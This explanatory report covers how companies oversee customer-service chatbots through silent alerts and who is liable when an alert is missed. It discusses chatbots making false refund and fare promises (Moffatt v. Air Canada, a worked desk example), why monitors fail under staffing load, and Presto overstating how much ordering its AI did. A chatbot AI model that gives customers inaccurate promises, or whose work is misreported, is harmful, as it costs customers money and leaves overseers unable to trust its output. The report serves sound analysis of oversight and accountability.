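California's privacy agency has adopted comparable rules for significant decisions, such as those on loans, housing and health care, and companies must comply by January 2027. A review counts as human involvement only if the reviewer knows how to interpret the software's output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. Few customer service chats involve such decisions, but a lender that lets a chatbot decide on loans should design its alerts to meet these rules.

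| Duty | Place | Status in December 2026 | Consequence for a silent alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclose the chatbot | EU | In force since August 2026 | Notice at the start, and preferably again after a supervisor hands the chat back |
| Disclose the chatbot | California, large businesses | From 1 January 2027 | The same |
| Disclose monitoring | EU | In force | The privacy notice covers the monitor, its supplier and staff who read chats |
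| Get consent to listening | California | In force, but courts disagree about suppliers | Tell callers at the start about live analysis and who does it |
| Disclose emotion recognition | EU | In force since August 2026, with more duties from December 2027 | Applies to tone of voice, not to typed words |
| Don't infer employees' emotions from biometric data | EU | In force since February 2025 | No scoring of the service agent's voice after a takeover |
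| Provide a person on request | Spain | In force, with time to adapt until 28 December 2026 | Private advice to the chatbot doesn't count |
| Connect the customer within 15 minutes or make an appointment | California, large businesses | From 1 January 2027 | Requests for a person need an open handoff |
| Offer a simple route to a person | New York City | Proposed | A hidden alert can't replace the single step and estimated wait |
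| Transfer callers on request | US, federal | Bill introduced in 2025 | None yet |
| Allow human review of significant decisions | EU | In force | The supervisor needs time to review and the power to change the result |

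## Who is answerable when an alert is missed or mishandled?

A company can meet all these duties and still cost a customer money. Suppose another customer of the furniture shop is about to order a made-to-measure desk for 310 euros. She asks the chatbot whether she can return it if it doesn't fit, and the chatbot promises a full refund within 30 days. The shop never takes back such goods, and EU law doesn't require it to. At 16:40 the monitor raises an alert because the promise breaks the shop's policy. The customer pays at 16:43 and leaves the chat.

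The service agent on duty has twelve other alerts open. She takes them in order of arrival, spends four minutes on each, and reaches this one 48 minutes later, at 17:28. She sees a finished chat and a happy customer, and closes the alert. The workshop cuts the desk at eight the next morning. The desk is too wide for the customer's alcove, the shop refuses the refund, and nobody else wants a desk of that size.

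| Party | What they controlled | What they knew |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor of the chatbot and monitor | What the monitor can detect, what the card can show, whether an alert can hold an order | How often the monitor fails in general, but nothing about that afternoon |
| Shop | Which questions the chatbot answers, how many people are on duty, whether a flagged order goes to the workshop | That the chatbot had made the same promise four times the month before |
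| Manager who set the threshold | How many alerts the monitor raises, and in which order they appear | That alerts often waited more than half an hour on busy afternoons |
| Service agent | Which card she opened first, and what she did with it | What the card showed and, from 17:28, what the chatbot had promised |

The delay was largely due to the threshold and the number of people on duty, both set before the agent's shift began. She could have opened the urgent cards first only if they had been marked as urgent. But closing the alert was her own decision. An email at 17:30 would have let the customer cancel before the workshop started, although the card didn't mention the workshop.

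### Who owes the customer the money?

The best-known ruling on a chatbot's false promise is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling, but linked to a page that ruled out applications after the trip. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied within the 90 days, but got no refund. Three months after the purchase, an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

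Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot had told Moffatt. The tribunal took this to mean the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It held that a chatbot is part of the company's website and that the company is responsible for everything on it. It also saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the website against another.

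The tribunal found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation. This requires that a company owe the customer a duty of care and carelessly make an untrue or misleading statement, and that the customer reasonably rely on the statement and suffer a loss as a result. The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, of which C$650.88 was damages and the rest interest and fees.

The ruling is a weak precedent because it comes from a small claims tribunal, whose decisions don't bind other courts. The tribunal decided the case on paper. Moffatt had no lawyer, and an employee represented the airline. Air Canada relied on its contract terms without producing them and gave no information about how the chatbot worked, so the tribunal never had to consider what careful supervision of a chatbot would look like. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, a message to a mailing list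 for lawyers, called the ruling a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. The tribunal also made two addition errors of ten dollars each, both to Moffatt's disadvantage.

A higher court reached a similar result in May 2026. Verbraucherzentrale NRW, a German consumer organisation, had sued a cosmetic treatment company whose chatbot told a visitor that the company's two managing directors, both doctors, were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, which they weren't. The company argued that the chatbot worked autonomously, that an outside developer had built and trained it, and that all the material it learned from was correct. The Higher Regional Court of Hamm held the company responsible anyway, because it had decisive influence over how the chatbot communicated. The court cited as proof how easily the company had fixed the fault after the complaint, with a new instruction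 and a filter for the German word for "specialist".

If the power to fix a chatbot afterwards proves control, a button that stops it during the conversation should be even stronger proof. The Hamm ruling also has limits. It prohibits misleading advertising and awards the organisation 260 euros in costs, so no customer had to show a loss. The court also allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

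DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) suggests that courts may in effect be making companies strictly liable for their chatbots, no matter how careful the companies were. *Moffatt* doesn't go that far, because the tribunal found that Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care. A company with a well-staffed alert system could argue that it took reasonable care. DLA Piper knew of no similar American ruling by June 2026, but a 2025 California law, AB 316, bars companies from arguing in their defense that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. They can still present evidence on whether the harm was foreseeable and who else was at fault.

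Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* reports that a Munich court issued a temporary injunction against Google over false claims in its AI search summaries, which the court treated as Google's own words. A Chinese court, however, ruled for the developer of a chatbot that had promised a user about $14,000. According to City News Service, the court reasoned that software can't make a legally binding offer and that the developer had done enough by warning users about errors. That case concerned a promise of money from the chatbot's developer. A shop whose chatbot explains its returns policy is in a position much closer to that of the airline in the Air Canada case.

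Under *Moffatt*, customers can recover what they lost by believing the chatbot. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* relies on a different rule, apparent authority. If a company makes someone look entitled to speak for it, customers can hold the company to what that person promises. A chatbot with the company's brand and an official role in customer service creates the same impression. If a chatbot offers a customer a 50-euro voucher as an apology, she has lost nothing by believing it, so she has no claim for misrepresentation, but she could demand the voucher under apparent authority. The rule was made for people, however, and a court that reasons like the Chinese one might refuse to extend it to software.

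In the case of the made-to-measure desk, the shop would owe the customer 310 euros by either route. Its contract with the vendor would determine whether it could recover any of the money. None of this depends on the alert, because the customer's claim would be just as strong if the shop had no monitor.

### Is it safer for a company not to know?

The alert does change what the customer can prove. It records that the shop's own software flagged the false promise more than 15 hours before the workshop cut the desk, which makes it harder for the shop to claim that nobody knew what the chatbot had promised. The four alerts from the month before hurt the shop's case more, because they show that the mistake was foreseeable. In legal systems that award extra damages for recklessness, such a record could make the case much more expensive.

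Making a company pay for every false promise it knew about and failed to correct gives it a reason not to monitor. Suppose a chatbot makes 100 false promises a month, each of which costs a customer 310 euros, and one customer in ten claims the money back. Without a monitor, the company pays 3,100 euros a month. Now suppose it buys a monitor that catches 80 of the promises, and service agents correct half of those in time. If the company has to pay for all 40 that were caught but not corrected, and for a tenth of the 20 that the monitor missed, its monthly bill rises to 13,020 euros.

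Over the same month, the losses that customers bear fall from 27,900 euros to 5,580. The company pays more because it now covers debts it had previously escaped, and a court has little reason to protect that saving. The example also assumes that customers find out. Most would never see the log unless they sued, so the real disincentive may be smaller.

The legal reply is that a company can be negligent for not knowing about a mistake, because negligence depends on what a careful company would have known as well as on what this one knew. Air Canada lost *Moffatt* even though nothing in the decision suggests it knew about the chatbot's mistake when Moffatt bought the tickets. A company that lets a chatbot make promises, and could check those promises cheaply, will find it hard to defend not checking them. The reply is weaker when monitoring is expensive or unreliable, since a careful company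 might reasonably do without it. It also depends on customers bringing claims, which few will do over 40 euros.

The law could reduce the disincentive by giving companies some credit for finding and correcting mistakes. American federal courts already do something similar for repairs. They generally don't accept a repair made after an accident as proof of negligence, partly so that companies aren't afraid to make repairs. They may accept it as proof of control if control is disputed, which is how the Hamm court used the clinic's changes to its chatbot. But the rule covers only what a company does after the harm, so it doesn't protect a shop that ignored an alert beforehand.

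### The warning before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

Knowledge matters more when a company would otherwise have no duty to act. In June 2025, OpenAI's software flagged the ChatGPT account of a user in British Columbia and passed it to human reviewers. O'Leary (2026), an OpenAI vice-president, wrote in a letter to the Canadian government that the company banned the account for breaking its rules but didn't tell the police because it hadn't identified the "credible and imminent planning" that its threshold required. On 10 February 2026 the user, who was 18, killed eight people in and around Tumbler Ridge, six of them at a school, and then herself. She had opened a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after her name became public.

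Accounts differ on who at OpenAI decided not to alert the police. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town where OpenAI failed to alert police*, reports that about a dozen employees debated whether to alert the authorities and decided against it. The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which relies on the same newspaper story, attributes the decision to management. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Faces New Lawsuits Linked to Shooting at Canadian School* (2026), victims and witnesses allege in lawsuits that the software had flagged "attack planning", that safety staff recommended telling the police, and that company leaders overruled them. OpenAI denies that the executive named in the lawsuits took part in the original decision.

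OpenAI's chief executive has since apologised to the town. The company has also made its criteria more flexible, and O'Leary writes that it would report the same account today. British Columbia has also sued, according to Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*. *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026) describes the company's argument that the cases belong in British Columbia, where the witnesses and records are. CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reported on 5 December that a California judge had ordered the release of the chats. No court has yet decided whether OpenAI should have warned the police.

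A shop is liable for its chatbot's promises with or without an alert, but the claim that OpenAI failed to warn depends heavily on what its reviewers had seen. A company might therefore be tempted not to review conversations in such cases. The plaintiffs also argue that the chatbot helped to plan the attack, a claim that wouldn't depend on the review. If O'Leary's account is right, the reviewers may have applied the threshold correctly, and whoever set it is then mainly responsible. The plaintiffs allege instead that the reviewers wanted to act and couldn't.

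### Blaming the nearest person

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human tends to take the blame, even if that person had little control over the system. She compares the human operator to the part of a car that crumples to protect the driver, because blaming the operator protects the reputation of the system and its makers.

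One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, for which investigators at first largely blamed the operators. A valve had stuck open, but a control room light suggested that it was closed, because the light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. A service agent has the same problem when a card repeats the chatbot's claim that it has paid a refund. Another case is the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447, in which the autopilot disconnected and the pilots suddenly had to fly manually in confusing conditions. Taking over a chat is far less dangerous, but it also gives a person control just when the software has failed.

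Elish's argument fits the 48-minute delay. A manager could see in the log that the agent took 48 minutes to open an urgent alert and discipline her for it, although no one could have read twelve other conversations much faster. The argument fits her decision to close the alert less well, because by then she had the promise in front of her and could have sent an email. Safety investigators sometimes ask whether a colleague with the same training, information and workload would probably have done the same. If most of the shop's agents would have closed the alert, the card or the training is at fault, but if most would have written to the customer, the agent bears some responsibility, although the queue partly excuses her haste.

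In the two rulings on company chatbots, Air Canada blamed its chatbot, and the German company blamed its chatbot and the developer. Neither defence worked, and neither company tried to blame an employee. With a silent alert, a company could also blame a named employee who had the conversation open and did nothing. Blaming her wouldn't usually get the shop out of paying, because employers are generally liable for mistakes their employees make at work. But it could lead to her losing her job, and it could let the shop avoid asking why thirteen alerts were waiting for one person.

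Ben Green is more concerned with what happens before anything goes wrong. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that require people to oversee software used by governments. He found two flaws. The evidence suggests people mostly can't do the oversight the policies expect, and the promise of oversight makes it easier to adopt software that is too flawed to use. Green proposes that an agency must first justify using the software at all and show evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then have a chance to review the plan.

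Responsibility at the desk depends on whether the shop would have let the chatbot answer questions about returns without supervisors. If the shop approved the chatbot only because people would be watching, and those people took 48 minutes to reach an alert, the approval relied on a safeguard that didn't work on busy afternoons. Whoever gave that approval, long before the agent's shift, would then be responsible.

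Green's argument applies less strongly to shops than to governments, because a customer can buy a desk elsewhere but someone applying for a public benefit can't choose another government. Imperfect oversight can also be better than none, since some alerts reach a supervisor in time. But the shop could easily follow Green's main advice. Before it lets the chatbot handle requests where a false promise could cost 310 euros, it could measure how many false promises its agents correct.

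### Human work that the figures left out

A company can also be answerable for how it describes its human helpers. Presto Automation sold software that takes orders at drive-through restaurants. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) found that the company had misled investors about how much of this work people did. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025), the first version of Presto's own system turned the customer's speech into text and showed it to workers at other sites, including in the Philippines and India, who entered every order. In a later version, which Presto began testing in June 2023, workers still entered about 70 per cent of orders.

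Presto told investors that its product eliminated human order taking and completed more than 95 per cent of orders without intervention. That figure counted only interventions by restaurant staff. In December 2023, the company disclosed that even by this definition, the average across restaurants using its own technology was 85 per cent. For another version of the product, Presto had published a supplier's figures without checking them.

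Presto's executives knew about the problem. One of them warned in January 2023 that investors weren't being told that "AI is doing NONE of the work". Presto corrected its statements only after learning of the SEC's investigation. It settled without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC ordered it to stop the violations but imposed no fine, taking into account its financial condition and later corrections.

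The case was about protecting investors, so it doesn't establish that restaurant customers had a right to know who was taking their orders. It is relevant to silent alerts because a shop that leaves supervisors' private advice out of its containment rate is counting in much the same way as Presto did, and could face the same accusation if it gives that figure to investors. The SEC didn't have to prove intent, because negligence is enough under one of the rules that Presto broke.

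Leaving agents' work out of the figures also makes it harder to assign blame fairly. If the shop's reports show almost no human work, its directors have no reason to hire a second person for busy afternoons, and the agent first appears in the records when something goes wrong.

### What an outsider would need to see

An insurer, a judge or a regulator who investigates the desk months later can't reconstruct the afternoon from the word "acknowledged". The shop would need to keep a record like this:

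| Record | Entry for the desk | What it helps to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger and version | "Promise outside policy", version 7, approved by the returns manager in March | Whether the rule worked as intended, and who chose it |
| Time raised | 16:40 | Whether there was still time to prevent the loss |
| Time read | 17:28, after twelve other alerts | Whether staffing or the agent caused the delay |
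| Information shown | A copy of the card, which quoted the promise but not the workshop's deadline | Whether the agent could see that it was urgent |
| Options available | Email the customer. No permission to stop the order | Whether she could have prevented the loss |
| Decision and reason | Closed at 17:30: "customer satisfied" | Whether she understood the problem |

From this record, an outsider could reasonably conclude that the shop and its manager were responsible for the delay and that the agent mistakenly closed the alert. The card made that mistake more likely. To decide whether the vendor was at fault for the missing deadline, the outsider would also need to know whether the software could have shown it. If it could, the shop chose not to show it.

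It is easy to forget to keep a copy of the card, and hard to recreate one later. Companies update their software often, so by the time of the lawsuit the card may look quite different, and the agent would have to describe from memory what it had shown her. A manager may also have changed the trigger's threshold since the alert, and could honestly describe the new threshold but give everyone the wrong idea of the old one.

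The log should also name the people who approved the threshold and the staffing. If it names only the agent, an outsider looking for someone responsible will settle on her, as Elish would predict. The shop should store changes as new entries, as in the protocol by Shahid and colleagues, so that nobody can secretly alter the record afterwards to make it look better.

The software already has most of this information, so recording it takes no staff time, but agents have to enter the reason themselves. If they spend ten seconds on each of 1,350 alerts a day, choosing a reason from a list and adding a few words, that adds nearly four hours of work, about 3 per cent of the supervisors' time. The company could ask for a reason only when money or safety is at stake, but the monitor would then have to recognise those cases.

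The shop also has to keep the log long enough. The chatbot promised the customer 30 days, so she may not complain until a month after the alert, which would be too late if the shop deletes its logs after two weeks. Keeping every conversation for years would create a privacy problem. The card and the decision take up much less space and contain less personal data than the full conversation, so the shop could keep those until the deadline for legal claims has passed and delete the rest sooner.

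*Moffatt* suggests that a company could hurt its case by withholding such a log. Air Canada disputed the claim but produced no evidence of what the reduced fare would have been, so the Civil Resolution Tribunal assumed that any such evidence wouldn't have helped the airline and accepted Moffatt's figure.
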